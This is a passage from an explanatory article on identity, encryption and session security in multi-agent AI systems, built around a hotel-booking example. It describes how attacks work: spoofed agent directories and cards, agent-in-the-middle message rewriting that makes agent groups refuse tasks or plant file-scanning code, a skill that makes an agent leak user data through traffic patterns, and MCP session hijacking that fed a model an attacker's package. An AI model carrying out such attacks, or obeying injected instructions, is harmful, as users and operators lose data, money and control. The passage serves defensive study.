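Most of Louck's paper, including its headline number, concerns flaws in the software around the model. It lists 33 findings in three platforms: eleven in CoralOS, a server that coordinates agents; eight in uAgents, Fetch.ai's agent framework; and fourteen in version 0.2.0 of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). One of the 33 combines three others. Louck calls these attacks structural because they work whichever model the agent uses.

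Some agent systems fail to check identity. CoralOS downloads descriptions of agents from a marketplace without checking any signature. When it hires an agent from another server, it requests a payment address from that server and uses whatever address it receives. In uAgents, a program looks up another agent's address in a central directory called the Almanac and does not verify that the address belongs to that agent. Louck connected the real uAgents library to a false directory, and a message containing a dummy payment credential went to the attacker's server.

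AP2 has an even simpler flaw. *AIP-Bench*, the dataset that accompanies the paper, describes a service that holds users' payment credentials and reads the user's email address from the incoming message. The service does not check whether the calling agent may act for that user, so an attacker who enters a victim's address receives the victim's payment methods. In the hotel booking, this would be like the payment company giving the traveller's card details to anyone who knew the traveller's email address. Louck classes the missing check as a gap in AP2's design, so a programmer who follows the specification can still reproduce it.

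The reported 100% success rate applies only to the attacks that Louck ran live, and it assumes the attacker is already in the right position. For the Almanac attack, Louck set the library to use the false directory. A real attacker would have to take over the directory or divert its traffic, and would also need a certificate for the directory's domain if the client checks certificates properly. The payment test stopped before any money moved, and all but one of the AP2 findings come from reading the code alone.

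Louck notified all three projects on 6 July 2026. Google's reward programme for open-source flaws declined the AP2 reports, and the other two projects had not responded when the paper appeared three weeks later. Version 1.4.0 of CoralOS fixed one of its eleven findings.

Louck built a program that sits between agents and services and rejects any marketplace or directory response without a valid signature. It blocked both the poisoned marketplace entry and the false directory address. This works well against someone who tampers with an honest marketplace's responses, but not against a dishonest marketplace, which could sign the poisoned entry with its own key. Louck suggests that the publisher of each entry also sign it, or that registries keep a public log of what they have signed.

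### How card signing works

A2A has its own mechanism for publishers' signatures, which version 0.3 introduced and version 1.0 defined in detail. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists the steps.

The hotel first puts its card into canonical form, a single agreed way of writing the same content. Two programs can write the same data with different spacing or field order, and any difference would invalidate the signature. The hotel's software removes fields that hold default values, unless they are required or are optional fields that somebody set on purpose. It also leaves out the signature field, since a signature cannot cover itself. Then it sorts the remaining fields by name, writes numbers and text in a standard form, and removes unnecessary spaces.

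The rule about default values is easy to get wrong. In the specification's example, a setting that turns streaming off stays in the card because somebody set it explicitly, but an empty list of extensions is removed. If the hotel's software keeps that list and the assistant's software removes it, the two programs produce different texts and the assistant rejects a genuine card.

Next the hotel writes a short header that names the signing algorithm and gives the key an identifier. The header may also contain a web address where clients can find the public key. The hotel encodes the header and the canonical card, joins them with a full stop and signs the result with its private key. Finally, it adds the header and the signature to the card.

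When the assistant receives the card, it reads the key identifier and gets the public key from the address in the header or from its own store of trusted keys. It then puts the card into canonical form in the same way and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed a single character of the hotel's address or skills since the hotel signed the card.

An impostor can pass the signature check by writing a false card, signing it with a new key and putting the address of that key in the header. An assistant that fetches the key from that address will find that the signature is valid. It has to decide separately whether the key belongs to the hotel, for example by accepting keys only from the hotel's known domain or by comparing the key with one it stored earlier. Ghumare likewise advises developers to check the signature first, then decide whether they want to give work to the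 organisation behind the key. A2A does not define how to make that decision.

A valid signature also does not make a card's text safe for a model to read. If the hotel's real agent had published the card in Keysight's experiment, the hidden instructions would have passed every check. The assistant should use the signature to decide where to send a booking, but still treat the card's descriptions as untrusted text.

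### Replacing a key

When the hotel plans to change keys, it can sign the card with both the old key and the new one, because A2A allows several signatures on one card. Clients that know only the old key can still check the card while others move to the new one. Later the hotel removes the old signature and withdraws the old key.

A stolen key is more urgent, because the thief can sign false cards with it. The hotel has to withdraw the key at once, publish a new one and sign the card again. A2A forbids clients to use an expired or revoked key, but its signing rules do not specify how a client learns that the hotel has revoked one. An assistant that fetches the hotel's current list of keys before each booking will notice that the stolen key is gone, but one that stores its own copy of the list will keep accepting the thief's cards until somebody updates the copy.

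Old cards are a related problem. A2A does not require the signature to include a date, so an attacker could present last year's card, with an address the hotel no longer controls, and the signature would still be valid if the hotel had kept the same key. Clients may also store cards to save traffic. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* lists delayed updates and poor version control among the risks of managing cards. Storing cards only briefly reduces this risk, as does downloading a new copy from the hotel's domain before any payment.

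### What A2A 1.0 requires

Signing protects only clients that check signatures, and A2A leaves much of this optional. In the software that AG2 documents, for example, an agent's owner must turn on signing and a client's owner must separately turn on checking. The table combines the A2A Protocol specification's rules on cards with its rules on connections and logins, as quoted in *A2A Protocol*, a summary of version 1.0.

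| Subject | Rule in A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|
| HTTPS for real deployments | Required |
| Check of the server's certificate by the client | Recommended |
| Authentication of every incoming request by the server | Required, by the methods on its card |
| Signature on the card | Optional |
| Canonical form for a card that its owner signs | Required |
| Check of at least one signature before trusting a card | Recommended |
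| Secure connection for fetching keys | Recommended |
| Use of expired or revoked keys | Forbidden |
| Choice of signing algorithm | Left to developers |
| Choice of which organisations' keys to trust | Not defined |

An assistant can therefore follow A2A's mandatory rules and still send a booking to an address on an unsigned card. A reasonable argument for leaving signatures optional is that, if A2A had required them from the start, small developers might have ignored the rule or signed cards with keys that nobody could connect to a company. But an attacker can remove the signature from a card, and a client that accepts unsigned cards will still accept it. Clients get the full benefit of signatures only if they refuse unsigned cards from any organisation that normally signs its cards.

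### Web domains and certificates

All of these checks depend on a prior link between a key and a real organisation. For public services, that link is usually a domain name. The hotel already has one, guests can recognise it, and computers have the software to check its certificate, so companies don't need to make arrangements with each other in advance.

An ordinary certificate confirms control of a domain but gives little information about the company behind it. If the hotel closes and its domain expires, a new owner can get a valid certificate for the same name, and an assistant that remembers only the name will mistake the new owner for the hotel. An assistant that stored the hotel's key would detect the change, but it would also raise an alarm whenever an honest hotel replaced its keys without warning. If a platform hosts ten thousand agents under one domain name, its certificate does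 not distinguish between them.

Domains are also less useful for telling the hotel's agent who is contacting it, because a traveller's assistant may have no domain of its own. The assistant often presents an API key instead, which the hotel can match to an account. Anyone who copies the key can pose as the assistant.

### Workload identity

Large companies have a similar problem inside their own data centres, where thousands of programs call each other. They solve it with workload identity, which gives each running program its own name and credentials. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues apply this to agents in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), an Internet-Draft that describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). One of the draft's supporters argues in IDPro's *Assembly Required* that the standards for agent identity already exist and the real work is to assemble them.

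Under AIMS, each agent has exactly one identifier, which contains the name of its trust domain, the area in which one authority issues identities. For example, the hotel chain could be a trust domain with separate identifiers for its booking agent and its pricing agent. Each agent also receives a credential that ties its identifier to a cryptographic key. The credential has an expiry date and should be short-lived so that a stolen one soon stops working. The draft rejects fixed API keys for this purpose because they last too long and do not prove who is using them.

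Before issuing or renewing a credential, the system can examine the agent and its environment. Engineers call this attestation when the evidence is a verifiable statement about the software or hardware, such as a measurement signed by a secure chip. Kasselman and colleagues use the broader term "posture assessment", which also covers information from the hosting platform and assertions by the operator. They do not require any particular kind of evidence.

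The agent then has to prove that it holds the private key, and not just a copy of the credential. It can do this with mutual TLS, but that proof ends at the first gateway that decrypts the connection. The agent can instead sign each request, or attach a short signed statement that includes the intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique number. These proofs pass through gateways. A thief who copies the credential from a log can't use it without the private key. A thief who copies a signed statement might still replay it, so the recipient has to check that the statement is recent, addressed to it and not already used.

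Under the draft, a language model must never have access to the agent's credentials. The surrounding program keeps them and uses them on the model's behalf, so a prompt injection cannot make the model reveal a key. But an injection can still make the model request a harmful action, which the program then carries out under the agent's real identity.

This is probably the best available approach within one company, since the company controls both the programs and the authority that issues their credentials. It is harder across organisations, because the payment company cannot rely on the hotel's identifiers until it has obtained the hotel's root keys and decided to trust them. The draft proposes a form of OAuth delegation in which agents exchange a token from one organisation's login server for one that the other organisation accepts, but the two servers need an existing relationship. A small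 hotel or an individual traveller may have no such system.

Attestation also becomes weaker at the trust boundary. The hotel examines its own agent, and the payment company sees only the credential unless the hotel shares the evidence. A dishonest hotel could approve any agent it liked. Even if the hotel is honest, its evidence about the agent's program might not cover the model, which often runs on another company's servers.

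The standard is still unfinished. The IETF's workload identity group, WIMSE, has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Much of what AIMS builds on is also unfinished. API Evangelist, a site that follows software interfaces, counted eight revisions of the group's architecture document since April 2024 and no published standard. SPIFFE, an older system on the same model, is already in wide use, so companies can try the approach without waiting for the IETF.

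### Decentralised identifiers

A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that its holder controls through a cryptographic key. The holder can often create one without asking a company or registrar. A client looks up a document that lists the DID's current public keys, then asks the agent to prove that it holds one of the matching private keys. DIDs suit an agent without its own domain, such as a personal assistant that moves between hosting companies. With some types of DID, the agent can keep its identifier when it moves.

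DIDs can also protect payments. Louck's protective program looked up the caller's DID, checked the proof and confirmed that the DID's document authorised the payment address. It blocked all six attempts to misuse an identity or redirect money, including one with a revoked DID and one with a replaced key, and let the authorised payment through. But the client needs a working DID lookup service. Without one, the program recorded the problem and let the request pass.

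A new DID shows nothing about its owner. It can prove that a party is the same one as before, but an attacker can create a thousand DIDs in an afternoon, each with a clean record. To learn that a DID belongs to the hotel, the assistant needs a signed statement from somebody it already trusts, and the obvious place to look is the hotel's website. Louck tested did:web, a type of DID that stores its document on a web domain. This type therefore has the same weaknesses as domains, though it adds a standard way to list keys and authorised payment addresses.

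A DID holder who doesn't depend on a registrar is also responsible for the keys, and for many DIDs nobody can restore access if the keys are lost. Louck found that Fetch.ai's uAgents framework, which uses DIDs, stored an agent's identity key and wallet key unencrypted in an ordinary file. Anyone who could read that file could impersonate the agent. Another bug made the framework create two wallet keys, use one and save the other. After a restart, the agent had a different wallet and could no longer reach money sent to the first.

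The same framework shows that a sound identifier is not enough if the software does not use it. The agents in the Almanac test had DIDs, but the library accepted a new address without requiring proof that the DID's holder had chosen it.

Companies can combine these systems, and probably should for a booking between strangers. The assistant can start from the hotel's domain, because the traveller can recognise it and the hotel already publishes its card there. Inside the hotel, short-lived workload credentials can limit which programs may sign or send messages in the hotel's name. A DID is worth the extra work mainly for a party with no lasting domain, which may include the traveller's own assistant. At first contact, the assistant has no earlier key to compare. It should therefore get the hotel's domain from the traveller, or from a directory the traveller has chosen, before its model reads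 anything the competing agents have written about themselves.

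## Who can read or change the messages on the way?

After the assistant confirms that it has reached the hotel's real agent, its messages to that agent usually pass through computers that other companies run. TLS protects only one connection at a time, so each computer that ends a connection has the message in plain text before sending it on.

### One request, from the assistant to the hotel

The assistant first requests a room from Friday to Sunday for under $600. Suppose the assistant runs on one company's cloud hosting platform. The hotel rents a gateway from a second company to filter incoming traffic, and the hotel's agent runs on a third company's hosting platform and uses a fourth company's model.

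| Stage | Form of the request | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant writes the request | Plain text | The assistant's hosting platform |
| The request crosses the internet to the gateway | Encrypted with TLS | Nobody on the network |
| The gateway checks the request and chooses where to send it | Plain text | The gateway company |
| The request travels to the hotel's hosting platform | Encrypted with TLS again, using new keys | Nobody on the network |
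| The hotel's agent receives the request | Plain text | The hotel's hosting platform |
| The agent sends its context to the model | Encrypted on the way, plain text on arrival | The model company |

Anyone who breaks into one of these companies can read the request too. The Internet-Draft *End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* (Chapman, 2026) gives the same warning about gateways, brokers, hosting providers and agent platforms. The traveller has no contract with the hotel's gateway company and probably doesn't know it exists.

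End-to-end encryption, which lets only the communicating agents decrypt the messages, would remove the gateway company from the right-hand column. The hosting platforms would stay there without further protection, because the agents decrypt messages on those platforms' hardware. The model company would also stay, because its model works on plain text.

### What an intermediary can do to a message

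A gateway operator who only reads the messages learns the traveller's dates and budget, and neither agent can detect it. An operator who alters the messages could change the traveller's choice from the flexible room to the non-refundable one, and the hotel would book the wrong room in good faith.

Replaying means sending an old message again. If the assistant approves a charge of $540 on Monday, a copy of the approval sent on Tuesday could cause a second charge. An operator can also change the order of messages. Say the hotel's agent asks whether the guest wants breakfast and then whether to charge the card now, and the assistant answers "yes" and then "no". If the answers arrive in the opposite order, the hotel charges the card. The operator can also drop a message. If the traveller's cancellation never arrives, the hotel will hold the room and charge for it.

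TLS detects altered, repeated and reordered data within a single connection, but it does not protect against the gateway's operator, who can resend an old message over a new connection.

### Experiments with intercepted messages

An intermediary can also write new text for the receiving model to read. He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, tested how much damage this does. They call the attack "agent-in-the-middle". (LevelBlue used almost the same name for its rogue currency agent, but that agent won work through its card and did not intercept anything.)

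The attacker in these experiments was a language model. It read each message meant for one victim agent, judged how well its previous instructions had worked, and sent the victim new ones. The victim's replies then spread the effects to the other agents.

He and colleagues built the groups with two common frameworks, AutoGen and Camel. The agents answered multiple-choice questions in biology and physics from a test called MMLU, and wrote short programs from two collections, HumanEval and MBPP. They worked in four arrangements:

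- a chain of three agents, each passing its work to the next
- a tree, in which two pairs of agents each report to a parent and the two parents then discuss the answer
- a complete group, in which three agents all talk to each other
- a random group of four agents, with new connections for every task

The attacker had one of two goals. In the targeted attack, it tried to make the group give an answer letter four places too late in the alphabet, or add a function to its program that scans the names of a user's files. In the denial-of-service attack, it tried to make the group refuse the task. These are the success rates for AutoGen on two of the four sets of tasks:

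| Arrangement | Wrong letter, biology | Planted function, HumanEval | Refusal, biology | Refusal, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.1% | 95.2% | 96.3% | 86.5% |
| Tree | 40.7% | 90.4% | 93.7% | 83.9% |
| Complete | 43.9% | 96.3% | 94.9% | 87.3% |
| Random | 51.5% | 82.6% | 89.2% | 84.9% |

Across both frameworks and all tasks, the attack's success rate ranged from 40.7% to 99.3%. Chains were vulnerable on the biology questions because each agent receives messages only from the one before it, so later agents cannot compare the corrupted message with the original. In a complete group, the honest agents can object, and they had good reason to because the wrong letter was not among the four options. An extra function in an otherwise working program is easier to miss than an answer outside the listed options.

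In the complete group, the attack's success rate on the biology questions was 43.9% when the attacker intercepted messages to the second speaker and 95.3% when it intercepted messages to the last. Persuasive wording also helped the attack succeed. The least persuasive instructions succeeded in 13.6% of cases when the second speaker was the victim.

He and colleagues then attacked two systems in which agents play the staff of a software company. In MetaGPT, which works as a chain, the attack succeeded in 75.7% to 100% of cases. In ChatDev, it never succeeded through the two executives who took no part in the coding, but it succeeded in 45.4% to 69.3% of cases through the chief technology officer and the programmer. ChatDev fixes the goal and the expected output of each phase, which probably made it hard for the executives to pass on a strange request.

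These figures depend on the access that He and colleagues gave the attacker. It could read and change every message sent to the victim, and it knew the group's task. It did not know how the agents were connected or which models they used, and it had no access to other agents, their tools or the messages between them. He and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get this access by eavesdropping on the network, but their experiments did not involve breaking any encryption. In a session that uses TLS properly, the attacker would have to run or break into a gateway, broker or host. The experiments measure the damage after an interception, not how likely one is. Most of them used GPT-4o, and newer models may resist better.

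### How MLS encrypts a group's messages

Messaging Layer Security (MLS) is the IETF's standard for end-to-end encryption in groups whose membership changes. Barnes, Beurdouche and colleagues designed it for messaging apps, where some members are usually offline (*The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Protocol*, 2023). MLS relies on an authentication service, which every member has to trust, to confirm which key belongs to which member. It also relies on a delivery service to carry the messages, and is designed to keep them secret even if an attacker controls that service. In the hotel example, a gateway or broker could be the delivery service.

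Each agent publishes key packages in a directory. A key package is a signed file that contains the agent's identity, the features it supports and a public key. Others can use it to add the agent to a group while the agent is offline. Each package is meant to be used only once.

**Joining.** The assistant creates a group with itself as the only member and downloads a key package for the hotel's agent. It then sends a proposal to add the hotel's agent and a "commit", the message that puts proposals into effect. It also sends the hotel's agent a "welcome", which contains what a newcomer needs to work out the group's keys. The assistant encrypts the welcome with the public key from the key package, so the delivery service can't read it. The assistant can add the payment agent the same way. A newcomer can't read anything the group sent before it joined.

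Every commit starts a new epoch, a period in which the group's members and its main secret stay the same. The members combine fresh random data with a secret from the previous epoch and derive the new message keys from the result. Each sender also signs its messages, so the payment agent can tell an approval from the assistant from one that the hotel's agent made up.

This would improve on the original arrangement, in which the hotel's agent relayed the approval between the other two. But every member of a group can read all of its messages, so the payment agent would also see the discussion about rooms. The assistant could avoid this by opening a separate group with the payment agent just for the approval.

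**The key tree.** A member that changes its keys has to send fresh secrets to all the others, and MLS uses a tree to do this efficiently. Suppose an airline's agent joins as the fourth member. Each agent has its own key at the bottom of the tree. Above them, the assistant and the hotel's agent share one key, and the payment and airline agents share another. All four share the key at the top. Each agent has only the private keys on the path from its own key to the top.

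When the hotel's agent changes its keys, it creates a new secret for the pair it forms with the assistant, then uses a one-way function to compute the top-level secret from it. The hotel's agent needs two encryptions to update the other three agents. It encrypts the pair's secret for the assistant, which can then compute the top-level secret. It also encrypts the top-level secret with the key that the payment and airline agents share. Because the function is one-way, those two agents can't work backwards to the pair's secret.

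**Removal.** When the airline's agent has finished its work, another member can propose to remove it and commit the change. The commit contains fresh secrets, encrypted with keys that the airline's agent doesn't have, so that agent can't read later messages, though it keeps whatever it has already read. MLS lets any member remove any other, so the software that uses it has to set rules about who may do so. Otherwise the hotel's agent could remove the payment agent in the middle of a booking.

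### Stolen keys

Forward secrecy means that someone who steals an agent's keys today can't use them to read yesterday's messages. MLS provides this by making members delete each message key after use and delete old tree keys when new ones replace them. The protection is incomplete while any member still has the old keys, for example because it has been offline.

Post-compromise security is the reverse, the ability to shut a thief out again. If someone copies the hotel agent's keys on Monday and the agent commits new ones on Tuesday, the thief can't decrypt the new secrets. This fails if the thief can still access the hotel's computer and copy the new keys. According to the IETF, a delivery service that works with the thief can also block the update from reaching the other members. Barnes and colleagues expect members to update every few hours or days. A five-minute hotel booking would gain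 little from this, but a project that runs for weeks could gain a lot.

Both protections cover only keys, but an agent stores much more. If the hotel's agent keeps its conversation history in plain text, a thief who breaks in can read last month's messages even though the agent has deleted the keys that encrypted them. New keys also do not remove a malicious instruction already in the agent's context.

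### The cost for 1,024 members

The tree matters most for large groups. With 1,024 (2^10) members, it has ten levels above the individual keys. A member that changes its keys encrypts one secret for its neighbour, one for the pair next to them, one for the next four members, and so on up to the 512 members in the other half of the tree. These ten encryptions reach all 1,023 other members (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512). Without the tree, the member would have to encrypt the secret separately for each of them. The tree reduces encryption work and message length, but the delivery service still has to carry the commit to all 1,023 members.

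Updates need more encryptions when parts of the tree have no shared key. In a new group, many shared keys may not exist yet, and the first member to update may need hundreds of encryptions, or all 1,023 in the worst case. Each such update fills in the keys above that member, so later updates need fewer. Removing a member leaves gaps, because the group must discard every shared key that the member had. In an otherwise full tree of 1,024 members, a removal takes at most 18 encryptions. Recently joined members also add encryptions, since they need separate copies until they receive the shared keys above them.

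For the three agents in a hotel booking, the tree saves at most one encryption per update. Two of the agents share a key, so the third can reach both with a single encryption, but each of those two needs two encryptions to reach the others. With so little saved, a small group would choose MLS for its tested rules on joining, leaving and recovering from the theft of keys.

### SLIM: encrypted sessions over a routing network

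Two Internet-Drafts apply MLS to agents. One, *Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging (SLIM)* (Muscariello, Papalini and colleagues, 2026), describes a network that carries A2A and MCP traffic. Its authors work at Cisco, and the latest version is from November 2026.

SLIM separates message delivery from session management. Routing nodes forward each message using a four-part name: the organisation, a namespace, the service and an identifier for one running copy of the program. A sender can leave out the last part to reach any available copy of the hotel's booking agent. The session layer runs at the agents. It tracks who belongs to the group, can resend lost messages, and handles MLS if the session uses it. In a group session, a moderator invites and removes members.

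When MLS is on, SLIM's routing nodes see only names, other delivery data and encrypted content. But MLS is optional, so a company could use SLIM and still let every routing node read its messages. Replay protection for session control messages and the check that an agent's name matches its verified identity are also optional. Someone deciding whether to trust a SLIM session therefore needs to know which of these protections are on.

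Muscariello and colleagues give no test results in their draft and do not report which parts of the design work in practice. They do cite published documentation for SLIMRPC, a tool that lets programs call each other's functions over SLIM.

### The Chapman draft: signed messages inside MLS

Chapman's draft, last revised in August 2026, adds encryption to A2A as an extension. A2A carries the MLS messages as opaque data, so gateways can deliver them without changes to A2A itself.

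Each encrypted message contains what Chapman calls a Governed Object, which includes the content, a unique identifier, the sender's identity, the time of issue, a stated purpose, usually an expiry time, and a signature. The purpose defines how the receiver may use the data, although nothing technical stops a dishonest receiver from ignoring it. The signature remains valid after the session ends, so it can serve as evidence in a dispute.

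The sender's identity is a DID that contains the agent's public key. Chapman requires the agent to use the same key for its signatures in MLS. Without this rule, an attacker could publish a key package that claimed the hotel agent's DID but contained the attacker's own key. An agent that receives a Governed Object has to make six checks, in this order:

1. The object has the required structure.
2. Its signature is valid.
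3. If it came through MLS, the signer is the group member that sent it.
4. It has not expired.
5. The agent has not already accepted an object with this identifier from this signer.
6. The agent's own settings allow the stated purpose.

The third check is easy to forget. Suppose the assistant signs an approval for $540 and the hotel's agent sends a copy of it to the payment agent. The signature is still valid, but the payment agent rejects the message because it came from the hotel's agent. The fifth check catches a second copy of an approval that the payment agent has already accepted. These rules also prevent the hotel's agent from forwarding an approval for legitimate reasons. The assistant would have to send it to the payment agent directly, or the hotel's agent would have to enclose it in a new message that it signs itself.

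Because the hotel's agent uses one key for everything, anyone who steals that key can both sign Governed Objects as the agent and join groups in its name. The DID contains the key, so the agent has to change its identity when it replaces the key. Its partners then need some other way to recognise it.

Chapman's design is implemented in Atom, open-source software that runs on a small public network. Two separate processes have exchanged messages with it, and a test on one machine covered a group of three agents, including a restart. Atom performs the key check and the replay check, but it does not yet recover when only some members receive a commit. No other team has built the design independently, so errors shared by the specification and the software could remain hidden.

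Chapman found one error by running tests written from the text of the specification. If a message had both a short lifetime and a distant expiry date, the software used only the expiry date, so a sender could keep an old message valid indefinitely. The signature did not prevent this, because the sender had signed both values.

### What each protection stops

The table compares TLS alone with MLS running between the agents, when the attacker controls a gateway.

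| Action at the gateway | TLS alone | MLS between the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Possible | Not possible for content; size and timing stay visible |
| Altering | Possible | The receiver rejects the changed message |
| Replaying | Possible | The receiver rejects the copy because it has deleted the key, but a group member can still resend old content in a new message |
| Reordering | Possible | Counters show the order of each sender's messages, but not the order between senders |
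| Dropping | Possible | Still possible; gaps in the counters reveal some losses |

Software can deal with some of the remaining problems by including in each answer a reference to its question, so that a "yes" about breakfast can't count as a "yes" to a charge. A time limit also helps, because if the hotel doesn't confirm a cancellation within a minute, the assistant can try another route or warn the traveller.

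### Filters that no longer work, and groups that fall out of step

Companies often want their gateways to read messages. The hotel's gateway may scan for malware, block known prompt injections, stop staff data from leaving, and keep records. It can't do any of this with encrypted content, although it can still check logins and limit the number of requests. The hotel can move its filters into its own agent system, where they run after decryption, but then it has more software to maintain. It could also make the gateway a member of the group. The gateway company could then read everything again, but the assistant would see the gateway in the list of members and could decline to continue.

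Group members also have to stay in the same epoch. An agent that misses a commit remains in the old one and can't read new messages. If this happens to part of a group, Chapman requires the agents to drop the session and set it up again, which is safe but inconvenient in the middle of a payment. SLIM lets an agent that has been offline rejoin and update its keys.

A dishonest member can cause the same problem on purpose. The IETF's standard describes a malformed commit that some members accept and others have to reject, which locks out those who reject it. Restarts are also a risk because an agent that loads an old backup may use an encryption key twice. As a safeguard, MLS has senders mix four random bytes into each encryption. A hotel that runs ten copies of its agent to handle heavy traffic has to make each copy a separate member or keep their keys synchronised, a choice that ordinary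 web servers rarely face.

### What size and timing reveal

Encryption hides the words of a message but normally not its length. With the methods TLS commonly uses, the encrypted data is as long as the original plus a fixed amount. This reveals more when a language model writes the message, because many services send each token (a word or part of a word) as soon as it is ready. An observer then sees packets whose sizes and timing reflect how long each token is and when it was produced.

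In an early attack, researchers worked out token lengths and used another model to guess the words. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that they reconstructed 27% of responses and identified the topic of 53%. Several providers then began adding random padding or sending tokens in batches, and according to *SkillWatermark* (2026), the attack no longer works.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tried to identify only the topic of a question. They sent 28 models a hundred differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with up to 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering questions from the size and timing of the encrypted replies. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that accounts for both missed targets and false alarms.

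McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how the attack would work if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find at least 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. That projection is weak, as they partly acknowledge. Even if none of 11,716 unrelated questions set off an alarm, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as one in 3,900. Among 10,000 conversations, an observer might then get two or three false alarms and, on average, 0.2 correct ones. The experiment shows that topics leak, but it doesn't show that mass surveillance would be as accurate as projected.

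The defences helped only partly. On GPT-4o mini, random padding lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%, sending tokens in batches of five from 98.2% to 94.8%, and adding fake packets from 98.1% to 93.3%. The fake packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic. Batching worked much better on most of the other models tested. OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025, after the researchers had collected their data. Some providers declined to act.

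Later work applied traffic analysis to agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites AgentPrint, a system that recognises which agent produced a stretch of traffic, with a score of 0.866 out of 1. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded teams of two to five agents working on ten types of task, such as bargaining, medical questions and contract analysis. A classifier that used only packet sizes, directions and timing identified the type of task about 85% of the time when all the agents talked to each other, and 86% when one agent coordinated the rest. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

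Padding every packet to the same size would not have been enough to hide the type of task. The classifier was still right 54% to 59% of the time without size information, because each type of task has its own rhythm of calls and pauses. Traffic from a single agent was enough for 66.5% accuracy in the fully connected teams and 78% in the coordinated ones.

A real observer would have a harder job. Pouryousef and colleagues told the classifier where each task began and ended, and every task belonged to one of the ten known types. All the agents used the same small model on the researchers' own server. The classifier's accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when it was trained on one arrangement of agents and tested on the other. *SkillWatermark* similarly objects that attacks using trained classifiers depend on whether the training data included the user's prompt.

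*SkillWatermark* also describes a way around this limit. The attacker hides harmless-looking instructions in a skill, an add-on for an agent. These instructions make the agent produce traffic patterns that encode information about its user. The attacker then only has to watch the encrypted traffic, so better encryption would not stop the attack.

Defenders can use traffic analysis too. *ANT* (2026) presents a dataset for recognising what agents are doing from their traffic, so that companies can oversee them without reading users' content. A gateway that can no longer read messages might still detect that a booking agent has started to behave like a research agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* points out that this requires training a classifier for each agent and provider, that the result is only a probability, and that guessing topics comes close to reading the content.

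In all these experiments, the traffic ran between a model and the person or agent using it. Pouryousef and colleagues' observer could not see messages between agents, so the leak from an MLS session between the assistant and the hotel's agent remains unmeasured. It may well be smaller, because A2A by default returns an answer when the task pauses or ends, instead of one token at a time. Still, the delivery service can see an MLS group's identifier, how often its epoch changes, and the number and length of its messages. MLS lets senders choose how much padding to add, and Chapman's draft adds no protection against traffic analysis. An assistant can hide more by padding its messages to a few standard lengths and avoiding streaming, but this adds some extra data and delays the first reply.

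## Can an outsider take over a session that is already open?

An attacker can read or change messages in transit only by controlling a computer on their route. An outsider without that control can still send the hotel's agent a new message marked as part of the traveller's conversation. Whether this works depends on how the agent matches incoming messages to conversations.

The hotel's agent may have hundreds of conversations open at once. Each message arrives as a separate web request, often over a new connection and sometimes at a different computer from the previous message. The agent can't interpret a message like "the flexible one, please" without the earlier messages in that conversation. So the client includes a conversation identifier, and the server loads the history stored under it.

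A session identifier shows which conversation a message belongs to, but not who sent it. If the server also accepts it as proof of the sender's identity, anyone who learns the identifier can join the session without breaking any encryption. This is session hijacking, an old problem for websites that use login cookies.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, written for the November 2025 version of MCP, describes two forms of session takeover. In impersonation, the attacker sends requests under the victim's session identifier and reads the answers, for example to learn a guest's dates. In injection, the attacker sends a request under the victim's identifier and the server delivers the result to the victim, whose model may act on it. Injection can happen when several servers share a queue of waiting messages and sort it only by session identifier.

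### Memory addresses as identifiers

A flaw (CVE-2025-6515) in oatpp-mcp, which adds MCP to a C++ web framework, let an attacker inject messages into a session without stealing its identifier. According to JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025), the software used the memory address of each session's record as the session's identifier. When a session closes, the computer often reuses that memory for the next one, so old identifiers come back into use.

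An attacker could therefore open and close many sessions quickly, write down their identifiers, and wait until an honest client was given one of them. The attacker could then send requests under that identifier, and the server would deliver the responses over the honest client's open connection, along with the responses to the client's own requests.

As a further defence, most clients accept a response only if its number matches a request they have sent. But many clients number their requests by counting upwards, so the attacker could send many messages with low numbers until one matched.

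JFrog, a software security company, demonstrated the attack with a Claude client and a test server that recommended Python packages. When the user asked for an image-processing package, Claude presented the one the attacker had chosen instead of the genuine answer. Installing it could have run the attacker's code.

JFrog's *JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025) rates the flaw medium, at 6.8 out of 10. The attack requires network access to the server and works only when the server uses one method of streaming over the web. JFrog does not report how often it succeeds. The flaw was a mistake in one implementation, and MCP's rules for its newer web connections already required unique and cryptographically secure session identifiers.

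### How much randomness helps

The usual remedy is a random identifier of at least 128 bits. There are 2^128 such identifiers, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Suppose a server has a million live sessions and an attacker makes 10^12 guesses, which takes eleven and a half days at a million guesses a second. The chance of hitting any session is about

10^6 × 10^12 ÷ (3.4 × 10^38) ≈ 3 × 10^-21,

or 3 in 10^21. Many programs use a standard format called UUID version 4, which has 122 random bits. That raises the chance to about 2 in 10^19, which is still negligible. The identifiers in oatpp-mcp failed because the attacker did not have to guess at all. The server had already handed them out.

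Randomness gives no protection once a session identifier leaks, even if the identifier is 128 bits long. The identifier may appear in a server log, an error report or a screenshot that a user sends to technical support.

The official Python software development kit (SDK) for MCP, the ready-made code that developers build on, had a flaw that let one customer send messages in another customer's session. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, explains that the server looked up a session by its identifier alone. The identifiers were random, but any logged-in caller who had the identifier of another customer's session could use it. Depending on the type of connection, the result went to the victim or the attacker.

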